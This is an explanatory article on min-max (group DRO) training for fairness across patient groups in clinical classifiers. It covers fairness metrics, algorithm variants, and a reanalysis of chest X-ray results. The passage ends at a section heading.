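# Min-max training for group fairness in clinical classifiers, and why fairer training losses may not give fairer test results

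## What does it mean for a clinical classifier to treat groups fairly?

A clinical classifier takes data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a hospital record, and estimates their risk, meaning the probability that they have a disease, or will die or deteriorate within some period. Doctors usually compare the risk with a threshold and act on the patients above it. Such classifiers often make more errors for some groups of patients than for others, where a group (or subgroup) means all patients who share a recorded attribute such as sex, age band or race. One proposed remedy is min-max training, which minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error, instead of the average error over all patients as in standard training. Whether this makes a classifier fairer depends on how developers measure error, which patients they measure it on, and what they mean by "fair".

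### Training, testing and the generalisation gap

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predicted risks fit the diagnoses doctors have recorded for a set of patients. A loss function measures the misfit. For yes-or-no diagnoses, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, or logistic loss. If the predicted risk is p, the loss for one patient is −log p when the patient is ill and −log(1 − p) when the patient is healthy. With natural logarithms, a predicted risk of 5% gives a loss of 0.05 for a healthy patient and 3.00 for an ill one, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. Counting wrong answers would be more direct, but Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that minimising that count is computationally intractable even for simple linear rules, so the loss is used in its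 place.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training method, selects the classifier f with the smallest average loss over the n training patients:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the data on patient i and yᵢ is the recorded diagnosis. Because every patient counts equally, a group ten times as large as another has ten times the weight. A change that lowers the larger group's mean loss by 0.01 therefore reduces the overall loss even if it raises the smaller group's mean loss by almost 0.1.

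Developers normally divide their patients into three sets. They adjust the classifier's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to compare versions of the classifier and choose settings that training leaves fixed, such as how long to train. They hold back the test set for a final score. *Machine learning in GI endoscopy* (2020), a guide for clinicians, warns against choosing settings by the test score, because the choice then fits the test patients too and the score no longer estimates performance on new ones. How developers choose a version on the validation set also affects fairness. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) point out in *MEDFAIR*, a comparison of fairness methods on medical images, that choosing the version with the best overall score tends to favour the majority group.

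The generalisation gap is the loss on unseen patients minus the loss on the training patients. Training acts directly only on the training loss. Each group has its own gap, defined in the same way. If each group makes up the same share of the unseen patients as of the training patients, the overall gap is the average of the group gaps weighted by group size. The overall gap can therefore be small even when a small group has a large one. For example, a gap of 0.02 among 1,000 patients and a gap of 0.20 among 100 patients give an overall gap of about 0.036.

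### Error rates, ranking and calibration

The counts in this table are invented. Group A has 1,000 patients and group B has 100, and a fifth of each group is ill. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifiers give each patient a risk of either 80%, which flags the patient, or 5%, which clears the patient. X and Y are retrained variants of the original classifier.

| Classifier | Group | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
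|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 80% | 5% | 0.875 |
| Original | B | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 60% | 10% | 0.750 |
| Variant X | A | 124 | 76 | 40 | 760 | 62% | 5% | 0.785 |
| Variant X | B | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 60% | 10% | 0.750 |
| Variant Y | A | 184 | 16 | 40 | 760 | 92% | 5% | 0.935 |
| Variant Y | B | 14 | 6 | 8 | 72 | 70% | 10% | 0.800 |

The true positive rate, called sensitivity in medicine and recall in computer science, is the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. The original classifier is worse on both for group B, where it flags fewer of the ill patients (60%, against 80%) and more of the healthy ones (10%, against 5%).

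Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that the classifier ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. For group B under the original classifier, the ill patient has the higher predicted risk in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of such pairs and the two tie in 42%, so the AUC is 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75. Tossing a coin would give 0.5. Real differences are often smaller than this invented one. In an intensive-care mortality model that Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) examined in *One Size Fits None*, the AUC was 0.89 over all patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The AUC also doesn't show the shape of the curve. Hardt and Recht draw two ROC curves with the same AUC; at a false positive rate of 10%, one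 reaches a true positive rate of 80% and the other only 50%.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In group A, the original classifier flags 200 patients at a stated risk of 80%, and 160 of them (80%) are ill. In group B, it flags 20 patients at the same stated risk, but only 12 (60%) are ill. Among the group B patients it clears at a stated risk of 5%, 10% are ill. The AUC does not reflect such errors because it depends only on how the risks are ranked. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe two risk scores from heart medicine, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, that had nearly the same AUC in two million British patients (0.771 and 0.776). But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

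A classifier satisfies equalised odds (Hardt, Price and Srebro, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, 2016) when its true positive rates and its false positive rates are each equal across groups. For this to hold at every threshold, the groups must have the same ROC curve, and each threshold must give the same point on it for every group. Equal AUCs are not enough, although *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) defines equalised odds as "same AUROC". *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) sensibly advises clinicians to worry less about the names of fairness criteria and to check which quantities a study compares.

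Calibration and equalised odds conflict whenever the classifier is imperfect and the disease is more common in one group than another. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy patients in every group, but 20% of patients are ill in one group and only 5% in another. Out of 2,000 patients in the second group, the classifier flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and 95 of the 1,900 who are healthy. Only 46% of the flagged patients in that group are ill, compared with 80% in the first, so the same stated risk cannot be correct for both.

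### A small gap or a good result for the worst-off group

Researchers use "fair" for two aims that are easily confused. One is to keep the subgroup gap small, meaning the difference in some metric between groups, usually best minus worst. The other is to make worst-group performance high, meaning the metric's value for the group on which the classifier does worst. Hoche and colleagues call these the egalitarian and the maximin principle. Maximin goes back to John Rawls's view that a just arrangement gives priority to the worst off, which *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning* (2021) proposes as a criterion for medical software. Most of the clinical literature compares groups with one another. Of the 272 papers that Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*, 248 used such measures, and only nine considered calibration.

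In the table, the original classifier has a true positive rate of 60% in group B, its worst group, and a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. Variant X narrows the gap to 2 points by missing 36 more ill patients in group A, while group B's rate stays the same. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Variant Y raises group B's rate to 70% but raises group A's by more, so the gap widens to 22 points. Y is therefore the least fair of the three classifiers as measured by the gap, yet it finds more of the ill patients in both groups than the other two. The AUC columns show the same pattern.

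The same change can also improve performance for the worst-served group and narrow the gap between groups. Hoche and colleagues describe an early-warning model for circulatory failure whose recall was lowest, at 0.48, among neurological patients. After they corrected the definition of the outcome for those patients, recall in this group rose to 0.631 and the gap between groups fell from 0.346 to 0.185, though the model performed slightly worse for respiratory patients.

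Methods that close gaps between groups have a built-in tendency to level down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain why in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. A rule that two groups must have equal recall doesn't specify what that recall should be. Developers who also want to keep accuracy high can equalise recall with the least loss of accuracy by changing the classifier's least certain predictions, from negative to positive in the worse-served group and from positive to negative in the better-served one. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a lung-cancer screening system with lower recall for Black patients. The developers first relabel Black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, until the extra false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by relabelling some white patients as low risk. Those white patients lose their follow-up without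 any benefit to Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to making one group worse off when no other group benefits. Their objection does not cover the trades that min-max training can produce, in which one group does worse so that another can do better. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, rule out such trades with a stricter condition that no group may have a higher expected loss than it would under ERM. A min-max classifier can meet the maximin aim and still fail this condition.

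In diagnosis, there is good reason to put improving the worst-off group's result ahead of closing the gap between groups. Zong and colleagues appeal to the principles of doing good and doing no harm. Finding one patient's pneumonia ordinarily does not harm another patient, so a doctor who overlooks it in group A for the sake of parity harms that patient without helping anyone else. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) argue that anyone can turn a classifier with the best possible worst-group result into one with equal results by making its predictions worse for the other groups, whereas the reverse is hard. They also note that some gaps have clinical causes. For example, older patients often have several diseases at once, which makes their images harder to interpret. Forcing equality in such cases may leave everyone worse off. Equalised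 odds can also shift a group's effective decision threshold away from the one in clinical guidelines.

The case for equal error rates is strongest where care is scarce. Zong and colleagues give the example of intensive-care beds, where admitting one patient can mean refusing another. The invented table supports their point. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds and assigns them by lottery among the flagged patients. An ill patient in group B then has a 27% chance of a bed under the original classifier, 28% under variant Y and 33% under the levelled-down variant X, because X flags fewer competitors from group A. Levelling down therefore helps group B here, though a smaller share of the beds goes to people who are ill.

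Unequal error rates also harm groups unequally when care is not scarce. Chakradeo and colleagues note that missed patients go without preventive care, while false alarms cause needless tests and lead clinicians to ignore warnings. Under variant Y, an ill patient in group B is almost four times as likely to be missed as one in group A, up from twice as likely before. Members of group B could fairly resent this even though their own detection rate has risen. The maximin aim gives no weight to this comparison, or to gains and losses among better-served groups as long as they stay above the worst-off group. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend also requiring that no group could do better without another doing worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to using gap measures to decide which classifier to deploy, but still accept them as a warning that a system may be harming groups differently.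 On these arguments, a diagnostic classifier should be designed to improve results for its worst-off group, with the gap treated as a reason to investigate. A classifier used to ration care should also be judged on the gap itself.

Whichever aim developers choose, they can optimise it only on patients whose data and diagnoses they already have. But the classifier needs to be fair to patients who come to the hospital later, and a result that holds for groups in the training set may not hold for them.

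## How does min-max training work?

Min-max training differs from ERM only in the quantity it minimises. If θ stands for the classifier's parameters and L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) for its mean training losses in the m groups, the objective is

minimise over θ: max { L₁(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) }

The table compares three versions of a classifier, using invented losses. Group A again has 1,000 training patients and group B has 100.

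| Version | Loss in group A | Loss in group B | Average over all patients | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.327 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.368 | 0.45 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.45 |

ERM selects P, which has the lowest average loss. Min-max training rejects P because its loss in group B is 0.60, and accepts either Q or R. The objective ranks Q and R equally, although R is worse for group A and no better for group B. Training requires each patient's recorded group, but the finished classifier does not have to take the group as an input.

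### The objective as a game

The largest group loss is awkward to minimise directly, because only one group affects it at a time and that group can change from one step to the next. Researchers therefore rewrite it as a weighted average. Give each group g a weight w_g, with no weight negative and all weights adding up to one. The weighted loss Σ w_g L_g(θ) can never exceed the largest group loss, since an average never exceeds its largest member, and it reaches that value when the worst group has all the weight. For version P, equal weights give 0.45, and putting all the weight on group B gives 0.60. The min-max objective is therefore the same as

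minimise over θ, maximise over w: Σ w_g L_g(θ)

Min-max training is a two-player game. The adversary, which is just a rule for updating the m weights, sets them to maximize the weighted loss, and the model adjusts its parameters to minimize it.

A set of weights also describes a mix of patients. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 correspond to a hospital where 80% of patients belong to group B. Min-max training minimises the loss on the worst such mix, which is why its usual algorithm is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The algorithm comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019). It accounts only for changes in the groups' shares, so new patients within each group must still resemble those in the training data.

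Developers could use ordinary training if they knew fixed group weights that led to a min-max model. Whether such weights exist depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if its graph over the parameters is bowl-shaped, so that gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters downhill, can only come to rest at a lowest point. The loss is convex for logistic regression but not for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in the convex case some fixed weights lead to a min-max model, though finding them is no easier than solving the original problem. In the non-convex case there may be no such weights. Suppose only three models are available, with losses in two groups of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0.6 and 0.6. The third is the min-max choice because its worst loss is 0.6 rather than 1. But under any fixed weights that sum to 1, its weighted loss is 0.6 and one of the others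 has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so minimising the weighted loss never selects it.

Balanced sampling draws each group equally often, which amounts to giving every group the same fixed weight, regardless of how hard it is to fit. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group DRO on two sets of photographs and on a language task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the photographs, balanced sampling came within 3 to 6 percentage points of group DRO's worst-group test accuracy. On the language task, it reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO, because equal weights overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

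### Group DRO step by step

Group DRO starts with a set of weights, often equal ones, and repeats four steps.

1. Draw a batch of training patients and compute the mean loss of each group in the batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a step size that the developers choose.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of the new weights, so that they add up to one.
4. Compute the weighted loss with the new weights and move the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest.

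Version P has losses of 0.30 for group A and 0.60 for group B. With equal starting weights of 0.5 and a step size of 1, step 2 gives 0.5 × e^0.30 = 0.675 for group A and 0.5 × e^0.60 = 0.911 for group B. These sum to 1.586, so step 3 gives weights of about 0.43 and 0.57. In step 4, a change that lowers group B's loss by 0.01 now reduces the weighted loss as long as it raises group A's loss by less than 0.0135. Under ERM, the limit would be 0.001, because group A has ten times as many patients.

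The step size determines how strongly the weights respond to the losses. If the losses stayed at 0.30 for group A and 0.60 for group B for ten updates, the weight on group B would reach 0.95 with a step size of 1, but only 0.57 with 0.1 and 0.51 with 0.01. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried all three values on hospital records in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. In practice the losses change, because the model improves on the group with the higher weight. If group A's loss overtakes group B's, the weights start to move back. They settle only when all the groups that still carry weight have the same loss. If a group's loss stays below that level, its weight keeps shrinking towards zero.

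The first step is unreliable for small groups. With the group sizes above, a random batch of 64 contains about six patients from group B, too few to estimate that group's loss precisely. Pfohl and colleagues also ran group DRO with balanced sampling, which gives every group the same number of patients in each batch.

The division in step 3 is easy to get wrong. The formula that Pfohl and colleagues print leaves the old weights out of the divisor. In the worked example, it would give new weights of 0.21 and 0.29, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The method adds little computation. Sagawa and colleagues found that running times for group DRO and standard training differed by less than 5%.

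Developers can also change how the group weights are set. Pfohl and colleagues tested versions that correct each group's loss for the group's size or for how common the outcome is in it. In another version, the weights follow 1 − AUC, so the group whose patients the model ranks least accurately gains weight. They still trained the model itself on cross-entropy loss, because training directly on ranking does nothing to keep the predicted risks calibrated.

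How the groups are defined matters as much as the update. Sagawa and colleagues combined an attribute with the correct answer, so that blond men and dark-haired men, for example, were separate groups in a task about hair colour. Pfohl and colleagues defined groups by age, sex or race alone, so ill and healthy patients shared a group. The adversary can raise the weight of missed diagnoses directly only when ill patients have a group of their own.

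### Variants and what each one needs

The simplest variant drops the weights. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) find the group with the highest loss at each step and update the model on one patient drawn from that group. They measure the group losses on a separate comparison set, so the method needs two sets of patients from every group. The final model uses the average of the parameter values from all steps instead of the last values. For convex losses, the largest group loss approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√T over T steps, apart from an error due to the limited size of the comparison set. A hundred times as many steps therefore reduce the remaining error about tenfold. A second version uses exponential weights, as group DRO does, and converges at a rate of 1/T, but each step needs a full pass over the data.

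Always training on the worst group looks riskier for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings, and they present the gradual update of the weights as their main improvement on it. Abernethy and colleagues discuss a common criticism of min-max training in general. If one group is so hard to predict that its loss stays highest whatever the model does, training concentrates on that group and neglects the rest. They suggest blending each group with the whole population, with p as the population's share. With p = 0.5, group B's loss under version P would count as 0.46 instead of 0.60. With p = 1, the method becomes ERM.

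Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, change only the weights given to an existing training method. In each round, a "learner" trains a model from scratch on the weighted data, and a "regulator" then raises the weights of the groups with high error by the exponential rule. The result is a randomised model that picks among the models from all the rounds. It is guaranteed to come within ε of the optimum for K groups after ln(K)/(2ε²) rounds, provided that a subroutine can find the exact best model for any weights. For two groups, losses between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, that means about 3,500 complete trainings, which is feasible for a linear model but hardly for an image network. Abernethy and colleagues object that it is unclear how to build the exact subroutine for non-convex losses, and that a randomised model can be a problem where decisions strongly affect people.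 In a hospital, for example, two patients with identical records could receive different risk estimates. Diana and colleagues concede the first point for classification, where their own experiments rely on approximate methods.

Their approach has two advantages for medicine. Groups may overlap, so a developer can protect both women and patients over 75 without splitting the data into every combination of sex and age. A relaxed version also lets developers set a ceiling on each group's error and minimise overall error under it, which helps when raising the ceiling slightly makes the classifier much better for everyone. The ceiling can apply to missed diagnoses alone. Minimising only the worst group's rate of missed diagnoses would be pointless, because a classifier could reach zero by flagging every patient.

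Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, break the tie between Q and R by considering only Pareto-optimal classifiers and choosing the one whose largest group loss is smallest. A classifier is Pareto optimal if no other available classifier is at least as good for every group and strictly better for at least one. R is not Pareto optimal, because Q is better for group A and equal for group B. Their algorithm trains a model on a weighted loss, shifts weight towards the groups whose loss is at or above the best maximum so far, and trains again. If groups A and B start with equal weights, B has the higher loss and the mixing parameter is 0.5, the first shift gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 0.75. Abernethy and colleagues and Diana and colleagues both criticise the algorithm for lacking a convergence guarantee, although on simulated data it did converge, in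 fewer rounds than an exponential-weights algorithm.

Martinez and colleagues also used min-max training to predict deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. The standard model was right for 89.5% of patients overall but for only 19.0% in its worst group. Balanced sampling raised the worst group's accuracy to 66.8%. The min-max model raised it to 72.6%, but its overall accuracy fell to 76.2%. Because the groups were defined partly by survival, giving extra weight to patients who died raises predicted risks generally. Much of the gain probably comes from predicting death more often, which a lower decision threshold could also achieve.

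Some hospitals do not record race or are not allowed to use it. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, replace the group weights with a second network that takes each person's data and recorded outcome as input and assigns an individual weight. The second network trains to raise the weighted loss while the classifier trains to lower it. If the second network's raw scores for four people are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights become 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The method adds 1 to each weight so that everyone keeps some influence.

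The method works only if the recorded data correlate with the unrecorded groups, as when postcode correlates with race, because the adversary has to find regions of high error from the data alone. A more flexible adversary can single out smaller regions, but it may focus on outliers. In the paper's experiments on income, law school admission and reoffending, the worst group's AUC improved, and a simple linear adversary did best. Performance fell when the recorded outcomes contained errors, because the adversary cannot tell a mislabelled patient from one the model serves badly.

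### What the min-max solution guarantees

A min-max classifier need not have equal losses across groups. If no classifier can bring group B's loss below 0.45, raising group A's loss to match does not improve the objective. However, a Pareto-optimal classifier with equal losses is also a min-max classifier. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* proves a version of this that assumes only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no other model lowers every group's loss at once. This holds because any model with a smaller largest loss would have a loss below the common value in every group, which weak Pareto optimality rules out.

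 That 2025 proof applies only where such a model exists, and the Pareto-optimal models may include none with equal losses.

No classifier with equal group losses gives any group a lower loss than a min-max classifier does. In an equal-loss classifier, the shared loss is also the largest loss, so it is at least as high as the min-max value, and no group's loss under the min-max classifier is above that value. Developers can therefore get the best equal-loss classifier by levelling down a min-max one, as Diana and colleagues note. For example, levelling down Q gives R.

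Min-max training should also avoid harming one group unless another gains, but only the Pareto version guarantees this. Under the plain objective, a third group's loss could rise from 0.20 to 0.45 without changing the largest loss. Positive weights on every group prevent this when the algorithm truly minimises the weighted loss, because a model that was better for one group and no worse for the others would have a lower weighted loss. Group DRO's weights never reach zero, but they can become too small to have a practical effect. The Pareto version still allows one group to do worse so that another can do better. Group A's loss is 0.30 under P and 0.36 under Q, so Q fails the stricter condition of Tan and colleagues that no group may do worse than under ERM.

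The size of the trade-off between groups depends on the data. Martinez and colleagues derive the ideal classifier for any set of group weights, assuming unlimited data and a fully flexible model. Suppose that among patients with a certain set of findings, 10% are ill in group A and 30% in group B. The findings are equally common in both groups, and a patient's group cannot be inferred from the data. The ideal ERM classifier gives these patients a risk of about 12%, because group A is ten times larger. Equal weights give 20%. Putting all the weight on group B gives 30%, which is correct for group B but three times the true risk for group A.

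The weights do not change the ideal classifier if patients with the same findings have the same risk in both groups. The same is true if a patient's group can be inferred from the data, since the classifier can then give each group its own risk. In both cases ERM already reaches the lowest possible loss for every group, and any remaining gap reflects how predictable the disease is in each. The weights can still affect real classifiers, which have limited data and flexibility, but better measurements may help a badly served group more than any reweighting.

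Group DRO has only limited convergence guarantees. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it approaches the min-max value at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, but only for convex losses and for the average of the parameters over training. Medical studies train neural networks, whose losses are not convex, and normally keep a single set of parameters. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) note that most guarantees are still limited to convex problems. They give the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee under group shifts and arbitrary label errors for a single artificial neuron, whereas a chest X-ray network has millions of parameters. The algorithm's loss is guaranteed only to be within a constant factor of the best achievable. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026)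 extend the theory to data that stay on separate machines, which would suit hospitals that cannot pool their records, but their proof also relies on convex optimisation.

Most of these results also concern the training loss. A network that memorises its training patients brings every group's loss close to zero, so changing the group weights then has almost no effect. Diana and colleagues and Abernethy and colleagues derive bounds for unseen patients, but these become looser as the smallest group shrinks.

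### Three meanings of "adversarial training"

Min-max training is adversarial in that an adversary sets the group weights, though "adversarial training" more often refers to something else.

In security research, min-max training means training on inputs that an adversary has altered slightly to cause errors. For each image, the algorithm searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains the model on the changed image. The aim is to resist tampering, but fairness can suffer. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network this way on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The error rate on unaltered images rose from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars, although there were as many images of cats as of cars.

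In fairness research, min-max training usually means training a classifier against an attribute adversary, a second network that tries to infer a patient's group from the classifier's output. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, alternate between updating the adversary to improve its guesses and updating the classifier to improve its predictions. The classifier's update leaves out any part of the change that would help the adversary, and adds a change that makes the adversary's guesses worse.

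The kind of fairness depends on the adversary's inputs. If the adversary receives only the prediction, the classifier learns to give every group the same distribution of predictions, which is called demographic parity. If it also receives the true diagnosis, the classifier learns to satisfy equalised odds, because the prediction must carry no information about the group beyond what the diagnosis gives. The proof assumes that both networks converge and that the adversary's loss is convex in one network's weights and concave in the other's, a condition that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell acknowledge most neural networks do not meet.

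*Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (Pfohl, Marafino and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the records of 250,509 Stanford patients to predict heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease. The adversary was given the true outcome, because demographic parity can stop a model from using clinical facts that differ between groups for good reason. With race as the attribute, the rates of missed cases became much more alike, with their standard deviation across groups falling from 27% of the mean to 4%. However, the false positive rates became less alike, and the overall AUC fell from 0.773 to 0.742. The AUC for Black patients fell from 0.785 to 0.740, and the lowest AUC of any racial group fell from 0.721 to 0.704. With age as the attribute, the overall AUC fell to 0.694. Part of the drop in AUC reflects how the researchers chose their final models, which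 was to take the most equal one whose AUC on the validation set exceeded 0.7.

An attribute adversary is therefore meant to make results equal between groups, while min-max training is meant to get the best result for the worst-off group. Medical papers often list both in one table, labelling the attribute adversary "adversarial training" and min-max training "GroupDRO" or "GDRO". Examples are *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025), which compares them on skin images and chest X-rays, and *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* by Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026). On chest X-rays, Kurian and colleagues measured a disparity in error rates of 0.163 for group DRO and 0.154 for the attribute adversary, where 0 would mean equal rates. The difference is far smaller than the standard errors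 of about 0.05. Their score measures equality between groups, which the attribute adversary targets directly and group DRO does not, so it cannot show which method does more for the worst-off group.

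## What happened when min-max training was tested on chest X-rays?

In 2021, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues tested min-max training and several other fairness methods on chest X-rays and photographs of faces. They concluded that large neural networks overfit to fairness goals, meaning that a network can look fair on its training data but still treat groups unequally on new data. The min-max results on faces support that conclusion, but those on X-rays are much harder to interpret.

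### Men and women in CheXpert

The X-rays came from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. For nearly all of the images, software derived the diagnoses from phrases in the radiologist's written report. For a separate set of 234 images from 200 patients, the diagnosis was the majority opinion of three radiologists who looked at the images themselves.

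Cherepanova and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network, to detect five findings: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid in the lungs (oedema), airspaces filled with fluid or pus (consolidation), partial collapse of a lung (atelectasis) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). They randomly split about 223,000 images into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and used a separate 234 images for the final test. Men made up 61% of the training images and 55% of the test images.

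The table gives the AUC for men, the AUC for women and the absolute difference between the two, each computed per finding and then averaged over the five findings. The baseline is ERM.

| Images | Method | AUC, men | AUC, women | Mean gap per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Baseline | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.002 |
| Training | Min-max | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.052 |
| Validation | Baseline | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.007 |
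| Validation | Min-max | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.008 |
| Test | Baseline | 0.816 | 0.781 | 0.047 |
| Test | Min-max | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.049 |

Min-max training widened the training gap from 0.002 to 0.052, because the AUC for women fell. The result therefore does not clearly show fairness that was achieved in training and lost at test time, which would appear as a small training gap and a large test gap.

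Min-max training minimises the largest group loss, while the CheXpert results are AUCs, so the wider training gap does not necessarily mean that the method failed. The gap probably widened because men had the higher loss for much of the run, so training focused on them and the network memorised fewer of the women's images. That would fit the validation results, where the AUC for women rose slightly even though it fell in training.

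### Equal averages with an unchanged gap

On the test images, min-max training raised the average AUC for both sexes and made the two averages equal, but the mean gap between the sexes on individual findings stayed at about 0.05. The averages were equal because the model did better for men on some findings and for women on others, and these differences cancelled out.

| Finding | Baseline, men | Baseline, women | Min-max, men | Min-max, women |
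|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.766 | 0.739 | 0.771 | 0.789 |
| Oedema | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.895 | 0.838 |
| Consolidation | 0.896 | 0.808 | 0.886 | 0.821 |
| Atelectasis | 0.637 | 0.570 | 0.758 | 0.826 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.895 | 0.925 | 0.891 | 0.927 |

The baseline had a higher AUC for men on four of the five findings. After min-max training, AUC was higher for women on three findings and for men on two. These advantages cancel out in the averages but not in the mean gap, where a difference of 0.068 in favour of women counts the same as one in favour of men.

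Min-max training improved the test result by the maximin standard, which is the standard it is designed for. The AUC for the worse-served sex on each finding, averaged across findings, rose from 0.775 to 0.816. Cherepanova and colleagues write that min-max training did not improve fairness on the test set, which is right if fairness means a small gap between the sexes.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from atelectasis. Across the other four findings, the average AUC rose by 0.010 for women and did not change for men. The baseline was also unusually poor at detecting atelectasis. Its AUC for women was 0.570, close to chance, whereas Irvin and colleagues reached between 0.81 and 0.86 on the same patients, with both sexes combined. Min-max training may have helped mainly by making up for a poor baseline.

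### Why 234 images cannot settle it

On the roughly 45,000 validation images, min-max training raised the AUC for atelectasis by only about 0.02 for each sex. Another network, trained with a fairness penalty described below, had almost the same validation AUCs for atelectasis as the baseline (0.633 and 0.626, against 0.637 and 0.631), but its AUC on the test images was 0.15 higher than the baseline's for men and 0.10 higher for women. Networks that perform alike on the validation images can therefore differ widely on the much smaller test set.

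Part of the reason is sampling error. Only 33 of the 234 images show consolidation and 45 show oedema, for men and women combined (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021, *Structured dataset documentation*). The 95% confidence intervals that Irvin and colleagues report for this set extend about 0.03 to 0.06 either side of the AUC. A rough calculation from those intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a mean gap of almost 0.04 between men and women even if the classifier served both equally well. The observed gaps were 0.047 and 0.049.

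The labels also differ. In the training images, the software marked atelectasis as uncertain in 33,739 images and present in 33,376. Irvin and colleagues found that when a report left open whether a patient had atelectasis or consolidation, the radiologists who looked at the image often decided on atelectasis. Counting uncertain reports as positive instead of negative raised their AUC for atelectasis from 0.811 to 0.858. A network's test score for atelectasis therefore depends partly on how its developers treated uncertain reports.

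*Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classification* (2021) avoided the set because it was very small, and instead used 33,745 test images drawn from the training data. CheXpert also has a second set of 668 images from 500 patients, labeled by five radiologists, but Garbin and colleagues note that it was not public in 2021. It has since become usable, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) combined the frontal images from both sets to get 720 X-rays of 700 patients.

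On the much larger validation set, the baseline had the same average AUC for men and women, so min-max training had almost no gap to close, and it changed little. A real sex gap might appear only with radiologists' labels, but the test set is too small to establish one.

The validation figures are also less reliable if the random split was made by image rather than by patient. About 65% of CheXpert's training patients have more than one X-ray, and those patients supply 90% of the images, so the network would have trained on other X-rays from many of the validation patients.

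Even so, the baseline's average AUC fell from about 0.95 in training to 0.75 in validation, a sign of heavy overfitting. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of network on the same collection, but kept each patient in one set only. Their average AUC for the same five findings was 0.81 on 22,274 test images. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore tested fairness methods on a network that generalised worse than it needed to.

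Comparing AUCs can also miss unequal treatment at the threshold where doctors act. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compared true positive rates in CheXpert and found a mean difference of 6.2 percentage points between the sexes. The difference ranged from zero for oedema to 13.9 points for consolidation. Neither sex was consistently worse off, with women having the lower rate for seven of 13 findings.

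### The clean case: recognising faces

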